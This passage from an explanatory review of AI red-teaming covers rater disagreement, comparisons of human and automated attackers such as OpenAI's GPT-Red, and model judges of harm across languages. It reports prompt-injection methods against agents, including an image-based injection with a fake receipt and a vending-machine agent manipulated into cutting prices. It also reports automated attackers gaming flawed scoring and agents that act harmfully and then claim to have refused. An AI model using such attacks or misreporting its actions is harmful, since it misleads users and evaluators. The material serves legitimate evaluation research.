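|---|---|---|
| Seed queries (simple requests) | 88.1% | 85.0–91.5% |
| Refined queries (the same intent in a plausible setting) | 82.8% | 80.5–85.5% |
| Attack-enhanced queries | 82.8% | 80.5–85.5% |
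| Responses | 72.6% | 69.5–75.0% |

Agreement varied much more between types of item than between languages. Zhao and colleagues deliberately made the responses hard to judge by writing safe and unsafe ones that resembled each other and were close to the limit of what each rule allowed. Red-teamers mostly have to judge responses, so the 72.6% agreement on responses is the more relevant figure for borderline cases. The results for simple requests are of little use for estimating agreement on those cases. All 13 settings are for widely used languages such as Arabic, Korean and Turkish, so the narrow ranges across languages may not hold for Yoruba or Khmer.

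### Slips and unclear rules

Two raters may disagree because one made a mistake, because the rules are unclear, or because they have different views of what is harmful. Better training can reduce mistakes and clearer wording can fix the rules, but if their views differ, someone has to decide whose view counts.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to distinguish these causes. They used ratings from 123 people for the same 350 chatbot conversations in DICES, a dataset from 2023. For each person, they trained a small model to reproduce that person's verdicts with simple rules, such as "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject". They then compared these rules with the rules that best reproduced safety experts' verdicts.

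Some raters called a conversation unsafe whenever the user behaved badly, even if the chatbot responded well. This was a mistake, because their task was to rate only the chatbot. Others objected when the chatbot dodged a harmful remark or asked a friendly follow-up question instead of refusing, and the instructions did not specify whether these responses were acceptable. Groups of raters also differed. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot replied kindly before changing the subject. Millennials considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

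The method finds patterns in people's verdicts but not the reasons for them, and Oesterling and colleagues tested its accuracy mainly on language models acting as raters. They also acknowledge that unclear rules and differing values overlap as causes of disagreement. Anyone who rewrites the rule on follow-up questions, for example, has to decide which rater was right.

More direct evidence about mistakes comes from a dataset of social media posts whose annotators highlighted the words that justified each label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts that some annotators had called hateful and others merely offensive. The words highlighted by people who chose different labels overlapped by 59% on average, compared with 57% for people who chose the same label. If careless reading had caused the disagreement, the overlap should have been lower among people who chose different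 labels. They had apparently noticed the same things but had different thresholds for calling a post hateful.

Discussing a disagreement can sometimes show whether the labelling guidelines caused it. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky and disagreed on 31 posts in a random sample. They settled 21 by discussion, which also improved their guidelines, and a third annotator decided the other ten. The 21 disagreements probably came from annotators' mistakes or gaps in the guidelines, although one annotator may just have given in. Even with the better guidelines, the same pair disagreed another 283 times on two harder sets of posts, mostly over rudeness, intolerance and threats.

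### Instructions for the attackers

Raters can only judge what attackers find, and attackers work from instructions too. Feffer and colleagues reviewed the instructions for 38 manual and 190 automated exercises and methods, and identified 13 ways they differed. Some only asked people to make the AI behave badly, while others listed categories of harm with criteria for each. Time limits ran from 30 minutes to two weeks. The review can't show what difference the instructions made, because the exercises also had different testers, models and goals.

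The evidence about effects comes only from the team's simulations, in which one model attacked five models, including a copy of itself. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results. These are the success rates per attempt:

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very precisely | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
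| Without examples / with examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without a definition of harm / with one | 18.7% / 15.1% |

The first row combines two opposite effects. Naming the harm very precisely rather than broadly raised the success rate for psychological harm from 20.7% to 22.7%, but lowered it for physical harm from 14.6% to 12.5%. The last two rows are weaker evidence because Feffer and colleagues did not add or remove the examples and definitions themselves. These came with the five original sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways.

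Feffer and colleagues also estimate that changing the type of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31). This is partly because some harms are easier to elicit than others, not only because of how the instructions were worded. An exercise may therefore find few failures because the models were safe or because the instructions were unhelpful.

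If human attackers responded to definitions as the attacking model did, an organiser would face a conflict, because raters need a definition to agree but attackers might find less when they have one. Giving the full definition only to the raters would be easy to try.

### When experts and cultures differ

Experts don't always agree, even when they have detailed rules to follow. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same guide to score 360 replies by language models to invented messages about mental health. The reliability of their scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, while researchers usually want at least 0.40. A reliability of 1 would mean that the scores depended only on the reply and not on who rated it. Agreement was lowest for suicide and self-harm, the topics where a bad reply could do the most damage.

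Like kappa, this measure can be low just because the replies are all of similar quality. But that would not explain why some psychiatrists consistently gave higher scores than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one emphasised immediate safety, another keeping the person engaged, and the third the person's cultural background. An average of their scores may therefore reflect an approach that none of them takes, though three people are too few to show how common each approach is among psychiatrists.

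The broadest evidence on cultural differences comes from Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo's *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026). They searched more than 1,000 papers for safety datasets that recorded raters' countries and demographics, and found only eight. They grouped countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey. In six of the eight datasets, knowing a rater's zone improved predictions of their ratings, even after accounting for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity.

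The improvement was small. Cultural zone explained about 5% of the remaining variation between raters in those six datasets, so most of the differences were between people in the same zone, and one Nigerian rater can't represent Nigerians in general. The differences between individuals are also at least partly consistent. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) collected 15,000 ratings of 150 prompts from 100 people and found that models predicted the ratings significantly better when adapted to individual raters, which would not work if the differences were random mistakes.

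Culture matters far more for some items than for others. Saakyan and colleagues also sorted raters into four broad groups, according to whether their countries lean traditional or secular and put more weight on survival or self-expression. Roughly 10% of items in most of the datasets, and 13.9% in a dataset of AI-generated images, were probably unsafe according to exactly one group. For example, all five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries found an angry comment about the Catholic Church offensive, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did.

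The 10% is a rough estimate. An item could qualify if two of three raters in one group flagged it and none of three in another did, which will sometimes happen by chance. With a stricter threshold, the share fell to about 3%.

### Majority votes and lone objections

Most studies settle disagreements between raters by majority vote. This gives developers the single verdict they need to decide whether to fix something, and it cancels out isolated mistakes. Treating a reply as harmful if any rater objects produces too many false alarms. If ten raters each wrongly flag 5% of safe replies, independently of one another, about 40% of safe replies will be flagged by at least one rater, but almost none will be flagged by a majority.

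But a majority vote also depends on who is on the panel. The 13 raters of the comment about the Catholic Church voted eight to five that it was acceptable. If five had come from the first group and eight from the second, and each group had voted the same way, the vote would have been eight to five against. Adversarial Nibbler's five-person panels had a similar problem with stereotypes, which one or two raters sometimes saw but a majority almost never did.

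A minority may also understand a harm better than the majority. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which introduced the dataset of AI-generated images, Black raters' judgements of bias were closer to those of raters trained in the safety policy than other groups' judgements were. The study did not record the trained raters' backgrounds, so training may not be the only reason for the similarity.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, warns that a project can raise its agreement score by removing the annotators who dissent. The project would then look more reliable but be less able to detect harms that only some people notice.

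Majority voting works well for factual questions, such as whether a reply contains working instructions for picking a lock. For stereotypes and insults, a developer should keep every individual vote and some information about who cast it. An objection is probably a slip if only one person raises it and then drops it when shown the same reply a week later, but it is a finding if several people with the same background raise it independently, even if they are outvoted.

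### When more raters help

Extra raters help most when raters make mistakes independently. If each rater is wrong 10% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time, and a majority of five is wrong 0.9% of the time. Adding more than five raters reduces errors only slightly further.

Adding more people helps less when they make the same mistake or share the same opinion. In BabelSafe, individuals matched the labels on 72.6% of responses. If everyone had that chance of matching on every response, independently of the others, a majority of ten would have matched on 89%. The actual figure was 82.7%, which suggests that most people leaned against the label on some responses. Asking 100 similar people would only confirm that they reject those labels, not show whether the people or the five models were right.

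When people disagree about whether a reply is harmful, adding raters measures the disagreement more precisely but does not reduce it. Suppose 60% of a language's speakers find a reply harmful and 40% do not. A random panel of ten would estimate the 60% share to within about 30 percentage points, a panel of 100 to within about 10, and a panel of 1,000 to within about 3. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites evidence from another language task, in which disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings.

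Precision is still worth paying for when a developer wants to compare two models, because differences between raters can easily hide a small difference between the models. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) calculated how many raters per item a reliable comparison needs. For one measure on the DICES data, the best number rose from 40 to 100 once the calculation accounted for each rater's habits, which is more raters than a developer could recruit in most languages.

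When a harm is visible mainly to one group, the choice of raters matters more than their number. If a group makes up 10% of the available raters, a random panel of three has a 73% chance of including nobody from that group, and a panel of ten has a 35% chance. Recruiting three people directly from the group costs less than enlarging a random panel until it includes three of them.

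## Do automated attackers find more than people do?

Disagreement between raters matters less when software can check the result. If the goal is to extract a password or make an AI agent send a forbidden email, a program can check whether the attack worked, and an automated attacker can try again within seconds. Three large comparisons of people and automated attackers mainly use such tests. Automated attackers did better in two and worse in the third, but the human and automated efforts were very different in all three.

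### Typing attacks or scripting them

Crucible is a website where the security company Dreadnode sets challenges that involve attacking AI systems. Users typically have to obtain a hidden string of text, which the site checks automatically. They can type their attacks into a chat window or write a program to send them. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. The table counts each user's work on each challenge once.

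| How the user worked on the challenge | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated sessions only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Both automated and manual sessions | 187 | 63.1% |
| Manual sessions only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |

The first two rows together give 69.5% for work that used any automation, 22 percentage points more than for manual work. But people still chose the strategy and wrote the program, so the figures are about how much people gain from software and don't show whether it could replace them.

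Users also chose their own method, and those who wrote a program to solve a puzzle were probably more skilled or determined than those who tried a few prompts and left. 41.1% of users never solved anything. The way Mulla and colleagues identified automation may widen the gap further. They inferred it from the logs, starting with rules that treated sessions of ten or fewer attempts as manual and those of more than 1,000 as automated, so people who gave up quickly counted as manual users. For less obvious cases, the team used two language models, one of which flagged 580 sessions as automated and the other 881. The team acknowledges that some sessions it labelled automated were probably manual.

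The difficulty of the challenges doesn't seem to explain the gap. The share of users who solved a challenge ranged from 4% to 95%, so users with scripts might have picked easier ones. But if they had solved each challenge at its manual rate, they would have solved about 48% overall, by a rough calculation from the published rates, which is almost exactly the manual average. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, although on more than half of them fewer than ten people used it.

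Much of the automated attackers' advantage probably came from persistence. Automated sessions averaged 472 attempts, compared with eight for manual sessions. If each attempt independently had the site-wide success rate of 1.97%, a session of eight attempts would succeed 15% of the time and a session of 472 would almost always succeed. The actual gap between their success rates was much smaller, which suggests that many automated attempts were near-copies of each other or had little chance of working. Still, one automated session succeeded only on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have stopped.

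Manual users who solved a challenge took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated solutions. These times don't show that people are faster at the same task, because few people would write a program for a puzzle they can solve in a minute. Users who combined both methods had a lower success rate, but many of them may have turned to a script only for the challenges they found hardest, after failing by hand.

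### A crowd against one search

People did better than automated attackers in a study where both attacked the same targets. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections could withstand attackers who adapted to them. The papers that introduced the defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but the team's attacks succeeded in more than 90% of test cases against most of the defences.

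The human attackers took part in an online competition with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. In each challenge, an AI agent had an ordinary task, such as looking something up in a calendar, and read text that the participant had written. The participant tried to make the agent do something else, watched its reasoning and actions, and could try again. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Software checked whether the attack had worked, and human judges handled appeals when the software got it wrong.

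The automated attacker was a search program built around language models. One model proposed attacks and another scored the results from 1 to 10. The program then returned promising attempts to the first model to improve, using up to 800 queries per scenario.

People and the search program attacked the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The gap between 75% and 69% is only about two scenarios.

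The 100% comes from a crowd and the 69% from a single run, so they represent very different amounts of effort. If 100 people attack a system independently and each has only a 5% chance of success, at least one will succeed 99% of the time. The search might also have done much better with more runs. If it had a 69% chance in every scenario, two runs would break 90% of the scenarios and four would break 99%. But if it always broke the same 20 scenarios and never the other nine, more runs would not help. Nasr and colleagues expect restarting to help a lot, because results varied widely between runs.

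Query counts are no easier to compare. The best participant needed as few as 50 queries, but that figure leaves out the queries of everyone who failed. Participants also put more effort into some scenarios than others, whereas the automated search followed the same procedure in all of them.

Which figure matters depends on the decision. A developer about to release a model to the public needs to know whether anybody can break it, because many people will try. The 75% and 69% figures are more useful for choosing between hiring one tester and running one search, but they are too close to settle that choice.

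Automated searches for new attacks did much better than automated replay of a fixed set. Against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, the search succeeded in 75% of test cases, while a benchmark's standard attack never succeeded.

### GPT-Red and the 13%

The strongest published result for automation comes from GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacking model. OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which an attacker and several defending models learn at the same time. The attacker earns a reward when a valid attack succeeds, and the defenders earn one for resisting it and finishing their original task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and the attacker has to find new ones. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on a recent GPT-5 model. It calls this the largest published safety training run of its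 kind.

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI re-created scenarios from another of Gray Swan's competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, for a prize pool of $40,000. An attack usually had to make an agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. Software checked the action in 39 of the 41 scenarios, and in most of them a language model judged whether the agent's final message revealed the attack.

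GPT-Red attacked one of the models from the competition, GPT-5.1, in scenarios unlike those in its training. It succeeded in 84% of them, according to OpenAI, compared with 13% for people.

The 13% is hard to interpret because it can't be the share of scenarios that the human crowd broke. Dziemian and colleagues found that people broke at least 35.1% of the scenarios on every model, including GPT-5.1. OpenAI's technical paper describes the comparison as one of average success rates, so the 13% is probably an average over individual human attacks. The competition's results look very different depending on what counts as a trial:

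| What counts as one trial | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Each attempt, all models | 3.2% |
| Each attack submitted for judging, all models | 12.8% |
| Each scenario, most resistant model | 35.1% |
| Each scenario, least resistant models | 100% |

The 12.8% covers 13 models, so it may match OpenAI's figure only by coincidence. It is higher than the rate per attempt because participants saw how the agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attack. GPT-Red could also test attacks on the defending model and submit only its final choice. The fairest human figure to compare with GPT-Red's 84% would be the share of scenarios in which anyone broke GPT-5.1. That share was at least 35% and could have been much higher, so GPT-Red's lead over the crowd may be much smaller than the gap between 84% and 13%.

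OpenAI's other tests indicate that both repeated attempts and training contributed to the lead. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched people when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did much better once it could query the defender, and GPT-Red did better still with the same number of queries. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-Red against GPT-5.1, since it used a range of its past models, up to GPT-5.5, in that training.

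Even if the 84% overstates its lead over people, GPT-Red is a capable attacker. After practising on a simulation, it attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It also attacked a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios. GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easier scenarios but stalled on the harder ones, where GPT-Red continued to make progress. Neither test included human attackers.

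OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When it reran the human attacks from the competition on the new model, none worked, apart from one that the software had graded wrongly. GPT-Red's success rate in the same scenarios fell below 4% of attempts. But nobody wrote new attacks for this test, so people who could study GPT-5.6 might still find weaknesses that the old attacks and GPT-Red missed.

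GPT-Red can attack through images as well as text. It uses an image generator to make a picture, which then appears in a web page or document that the agent reads. In one example, it produced a realistic coffee shop receipt with a false web address. A picture that replaces a real one must preserve the facts the user needs, so the attack is harder to notice than an obviously fake page. However, the 84% figure doesn't separate images from text, and OpenAI says GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, and on getting models to comply with requests they should refuse.

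OpenAI also cautions that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. The comparison could not test this, because people had already designed the scenarios and chosen the harmful actions. Failures that nobody has specified can be important, especially in new media. For example, people who tested GPT-4o's speech mode found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Rewarding an automated attacker only for stealing data would not train it to report such a failure.

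### When can two success rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they represent quantities that are meaningful to compare and if each rate measures its quantity accurately. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. Comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under an old one would not show that the new treatment was better, however many patients took part.

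Comparing a crowd with a single search breaks this condition, as does comparing GPT-Red's chosen attacks with an average over human ones. Both of Crucible's rates count users who solved a challenge, but those users picked their own method, so any difference between the rates could come from the users rather than the method.

Even rates from the same competition can mislead. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues gave participants the same task with and without it. These are some of the success rates per attempt:

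| Defence | Model | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.8% | 43.7% |
| Protect AI Detector | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 12.8% | 32.5% |
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 11.1% | 0.4% |

Attacks succeeded more often with the first three defences than without them, probably because participants behaved differently on the two versions. Some may have solved one version and reused what they had learned on the other. The scoring also encouraged people to continue after a success, because shorter attacks earned more points and the shortest one on each challenge won $200. Someone with a working attack could therefore submit many shorter versions of it, and each one that worked raised the success rate. An automated attacker that stopped once it succeeded would have a lower success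 rate per attempt even if it were just as good at finding failures.

The second condition, accurate measurement, can fail if the judge makes more mistakes about one side's attacks than the other's. Some automated methods add nonsense text to a prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that this may confuse the model into giving made-up answers, which common model judges tend to count as successes. Attacks that people write in ordinary sentences would get less of this false credit. Checking whether the reply contains a hidden string avoids most of the problem, since a confused reply is unlikely to contain the right string.

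Flawed test prompts may also inflate attackers' success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks. Ten concerned political activities that OpenAI's rules supposedly banned. In the team's judgment, answering would clearly break the rules for only one of the ten, be borderline for seven, and be clearly acceptable for two. Getting a model to answer an acceptable question raises an attacker's success rate without revealing a failure.

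Chouldechova and colleagues note that red-teaming can be valuable without producing any rates. One confirmed example proves that a failure is possible. The human crowd in the competition proved that failure was possible in each of the 29 scenarios, and that finding holds regardless of how many people took part.

### One trick, many successes

An attacker can have a high success rate and still miss most of a model's weaknesses. Suppose one tactic works 60% of the time and another works 40%. An attacker that uses only the first succeeds 60% of the time, while one that splits its attempts equally succeeds 50%. Training that rewards only success will therefore push an attacker to abandon the second tactic, although the developer needs to fix both weaknesses.

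OpenAI ran into this problem in early experiments for GPT-Red, when an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. To fix this, OpenAI used many defenders with different strengths, so that one tactic would not work on all of them. In a run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. OpenAI also reports that the final model's attacks are very diverse, but it bases this judgement on reading examples. OpenAI says earlier automated attackers often repeated known tactics or produced new ones that didn't work.

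The evidence on whether automation invents new tactics is mixed. Nasr and colleagues' search program tried different encodings, languages and disguises, but they noticed no completely new strategy. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a class of attack that imitates the target model's own reasoning. The success rate of these attacks reached at least 95% on GPT-5.1 and was below 10% on GPT-5.6, after training. But Dziemian and colleagues found that human participants in the late 2025 competition used the same general idea, and it had the highest success rate of any strategy there. GPT-Red may still have discovered it independently.

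People also repeat themselves. The 50 most active participants in that competition accounted for about 88% of the activity. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The number of participants therefore overstates how many approaches the crowd tried. One good template can produce successes for weeks, so the fairly steady rise in total successes throughout the competition doesn't mean that participants kept finding new weaknesses.

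Automated attackers can also exploit the scoring rule. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, an attacker learned to raise its score through repetition, which revealed nothing about the defence. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they were real.

In OpenAI's experiments, one model had instructions not to use emojis or other symbols, and a program checked its replies. The program counted Chinese characters as forbidden symbols, so an attacking model learned to prompt it for replies in Chinese. Even a polite, correct reply in Chinese could fail. A similar program in a multilingual test could make a model look unsafe in every language that doesn't use the Latin alphabet.

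Scoring errors distort the results more when the attacker is automated, because an attacker trained to maximise its score will exploit a flaw repeatedly, while a person might stumble on it once or twice. An error that affects 1% of human attacks could account for most of an automated attacker's successes. A person therefore has to read at least a sample of the successes, even when a program has checked all of them.

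### Harms that no program can check

The evidence for automation is strongest where a program can check the result, because automated search uses a verdict on each attempt to improve its attacks. In a search for insults in Khmer, either a Khmer speaker would have to judge each attempt during the search, or the developer would have to rely on a model as the judge. If that model doesn't recognise a Khmer insult, the attacker can't tell that the attempt worked, and it may learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly flags.

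An automated attacker also needs a goal. In the competition that OpenAI re-created, the goals, such as marking an important email as read, were clear to anyone. For culturally dependent harm, working out the goals is a large part of the job. Before Singapore's 2024 challenge, experts from nine countries had to establish that testers should look for caste bias in India and age bias in Vietnam. A model could have suggested some of these goals, but somebody who knows the country would still have to say which ones matter and what is missing.

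None of the three comparisons tested this kind of harm, so they don't show whether people or automated attackers would find more of it. Adversarial Nibbler and Singapore's 2024 challenge show that people can find it, but neither compared people with an automated attacker. Seed2Harvest combines the two by having a model expand prompts that people have written. Appen argues that resistance to attacks like GPT-Red's may not carry over to new languages and media. The company sells human evaluation, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but OpenAI's headline results don't rule it out. Appen's own study of 363 scenarios in US English and Mexican Spanish used native-speaking raters to compare languages and media, but didn't compare people with automated attackers.

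A fair test could give both sides the same amount of time from people who know the language and culture, since that time is the scarcest resource. Suppose a developer has 50 hours of Khmer speakers' time. If a speaker takes 15 minutes to write each attack and three speakers spend 30 seconds each judging the reply, they can complete about 180 attacks. If software writes the attacks and the speakers only judge the replies, they can complete 2,000. The software would then find as many kinds of failure as people do even if each of its attacks were only about an eleventh as likely to reveal a new one.

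Nobody has shown whether current models would do better or worse than that. A model that has little information about Cambodia might produce 2,000 versions of an insult that would be just as recognisable in English. To find out, raters would have to judge the human and automated attacks without knowing which were which, and the developer would have to count different kinds of failure, because hundreds of successful attacks might all be examples of the same kind.

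## Can models judge harm in place of people in every language and medium?

In the last example, judging 2,000 replies used up all 50 hours of the Khmer speakers' time. A model could judge the same replies for about $2, at the price reported in the TikTok study. A developer can rely on the model only if its judgments are close to those of Khmer speakers, and checking this requires some labels from Khmer speakers.

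A model judge is usually a general-purpose language model with written instructions. *IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026), a study of jailbreaks in Indian languages, used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and gave it the tested model's safety policy, the user's request and the reply. The judge gave its reasons and scored the reply from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. Other teams use a classifier, which costs less to run but is harder to adapt to a new definition of harm.

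To check a judge, people label a sample of the same replies, ideally without seeing its verdicts. Comparing their labels with the verdicts gives the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of safe replies that it passes.

### Two equally safe languages

The earlier formula for the success rate that an imperfect judge reports also works for failure rates. With a true failure rate $r$, sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, it becomes

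$$m = s\,r + (1-c)(1-r)$$

Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 5% of requests in each of two languages. In the first language, the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The judge correctly flags 4.5% of all replies and wrongly flags another 9.5%, so it reports a failure rate of 14%. In the second language, its sensitivity is 70% and its specificity is 95%, so it reports about 8%. A developer who trusted these figures would spend money on fixing the model in the first language, though it is equally safe in both.

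False alarms cause most of the error because there are 19 safe replies for every harmful one. They distort success rates per goal even more. If a judge with 99% specificity reads 50 safe replies to attempts at one goal, it has about a 40% chance of flagging at least one of them, and the goal then counts as achieved.

A developer who knows $s$ and $c$ can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$r = \frac{m + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

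This gives $(0.14 + 0.90 - 1)/0.80$ for the first language and $(0.0825 + 0.95 - 1)/0.65$ for the second, both equal to 5%. Epidemiologists have long used this correction, called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to account for errors in medical tests. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines its use with model judges. The estimator's denominator, known as Youden's $J$, measures the judge's quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and safe replies equally often. When $J$ is small, dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator.

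### Ten harmful replies in 200

In practice, nobody knows $s$ and $c$ exactly. If people label 200 random replies in the first language, only about ten will be harmful. If the judge flags nine of those ten, its true sensitivity could be from about 55% to nearly 100%. The other 190 replies give a better estimate of specificity, but the true value could still be from about 85% to 94%.

That range is too wide for the correction to be very useful. With a reported rate of 14%, the true failure rate would be zero if specificity were 86% and nearly 10% if it were 94%. Estimating specificity to within one percentage point would take about 3,500 safe replies.

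In this example, the developer would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge. The 200 human labels alone give a failure rate of 5%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The corrected machine rate has a margin of about five points, even if the judge has labelled a million replies. Fiedler notes that epidemiologists also found that a corrected estimate can have a larger average error than the raw one.

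Each language needs some human labels of its own, because the judge's error rates in English may not hold elsewhere. Suppose the first language is English and the second is Khmer. Correcting the Khmer result with the English error rates gives $(0.0825 - 0.10)/0.80$, or about −2%, which is impossible. The correction also widens the false gap between the languages from about six points to seven. At 30 seconds per verdict, three raters can each label the same 200 replies in a combined five hours.

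### A joint test in ten languages

The broadest test of a judge's errors across languages comes from government institutes in Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the EU. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports how two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered prompts in English and nine other languages. This is the exercise that found the 31-point gap in Kiswahili. The full English set had 699 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. A third model judged whether each reply was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and people then reviewed the verdicts.

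The judge and the people disagreed on more than 5% of verdicts in six of the ten languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). These percentages are hard to compare. The French team, for example, reports 97% agreement on whether replies were acceptable and says most disputes concerned refusals. Disagreement in Cantonese was below 5%, but the Cantonese test had no jailbreak prompts, which caused the most disputes in every other non-English language where they were used. The two models also rarely answered entirely in Cantonese, and one replied in English half the time and in Mandarin 42% of the time. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that the judge can assess Cantonese.

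The Japanese team published full counts for 400 prompts per model, from which the table is calculated.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, flagged by the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable replies flagged by the judge | 0 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Sensitivity | 51% | 37% |

The judge agreed with people more often on the second model but missed a larger share of the harmful replies. It found that the second model failed on fewer than 3% of prompts, while people found failures on 7.5%. Correcting the judge's figure using its sensitivity on the first model (the share of harmful replies it caught) would raise the estimate only to 5.4%. The same judge's sensitivity can therefore differ between models even when the language and prompts are the same, although with 30 harmful replies,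 some of this difference may be due to chance.

Poor Japanese was probably not the main cause, since 62% of the outputs in this part of the test were in English. Across languages, the judge's most common mistake was to accept a reply that began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. In one French case, a model instructed to keep a password secret declined to reveal it, but told the user that the password was *not* a certain word, which was in fact the password. The judge treated this as a refusal and recorded a failed attack.

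The true error rate may be higher than the table shows. The Japanese annotators could see the judge's verdicts and the name of the model, so they may have accepted some verdicts they would not have reached on their own. That could also help explain why there were no false alarms.

### When a refusal is too polite to recognise

Vij and colleagues also found that in most languages the models explained their refusals or suggested a legal alternative, but the Farsi explanations were poorer than the English ones. Refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct "no", which annotators thought reflected local ideas of politeness.

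This indirectness led the judge to miss refusals. Farsi refusals often began with an explanation and declined the request later, and the judge missed most refusals that did not come at the very beginning. In Japanese, it missed 159 of the 376 refusals people identified. In Kiswahili, by contrast, it counted significantly more refusals than people did, though it also missed one that opened with "Sorry, I can't". A developer who used the judge to compare a model's refusal rates in Farsi and Kiswahili could easily get wrong which rate was higher.

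Tone can also matter for harm. When a user asked about denying girls an education, the English reply condemned the idea, while the Farsi reply disagreed only gently and mentioned that girls could benefit from schooling. Both replies were acceptable under the guidelines, but the Farsi annotator thought the milder one might reinforce the user's belief. Making the judge follow the guidelines more closely would not have fixed this, because the annotator objected to the guidelines themselves.

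Other errors came from a lack of local knowledge. The Cantonese annotator found that the judge ignored regional context and was too confident about whether something was fictional. The Farsi annotator described a pair of stories about a hero who uses illegal ammunition. The judge rejected the Farsi story, whose hero had an Afghan name, and accepted the English one, whose hero was called Caleb. This might be bias, but one pair of stories can't prove it, especially when the language, name and text all differ.

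Human reviewers were not always consistent either. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same reply again. The judge's explanation sometimes helped them reconsider. Most languages had few reviewers and little cross-checking.

A later exercise by the same network tested AI agents in nine languages and used two judges, a large closed model and a smaller open model that officially supports only English. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, explain that the judges read each agent's reasoning, tool use and final answer, since an agent may carry out a harmful task and then claim to have refused. The design makes the judges look better than they are, because annotators could again see the judges' verdicts and the disagreement rate leaves out cases that people marked as impossible to assess.

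### 3,000 checks in Indian languages

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) used GPT-4o to judge 60,000 replies from ten models in 12 South Asian languages. The prompts concerned caste, religion, politics, health and other locally sensitive subjects, and native speakers had translated them from English. GPT-4o labelled each reply as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual annotators then labelled 3,000 of the replies, spread evenly across languages, models and types of harm.

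On average, the judge agreed with the annotators almost as much as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.64, compared with 0.67). The judge's kappa ranged from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi, and from 0.56 for deliberately ambiguous prompts to 0.71 for requests for harmful instructions.

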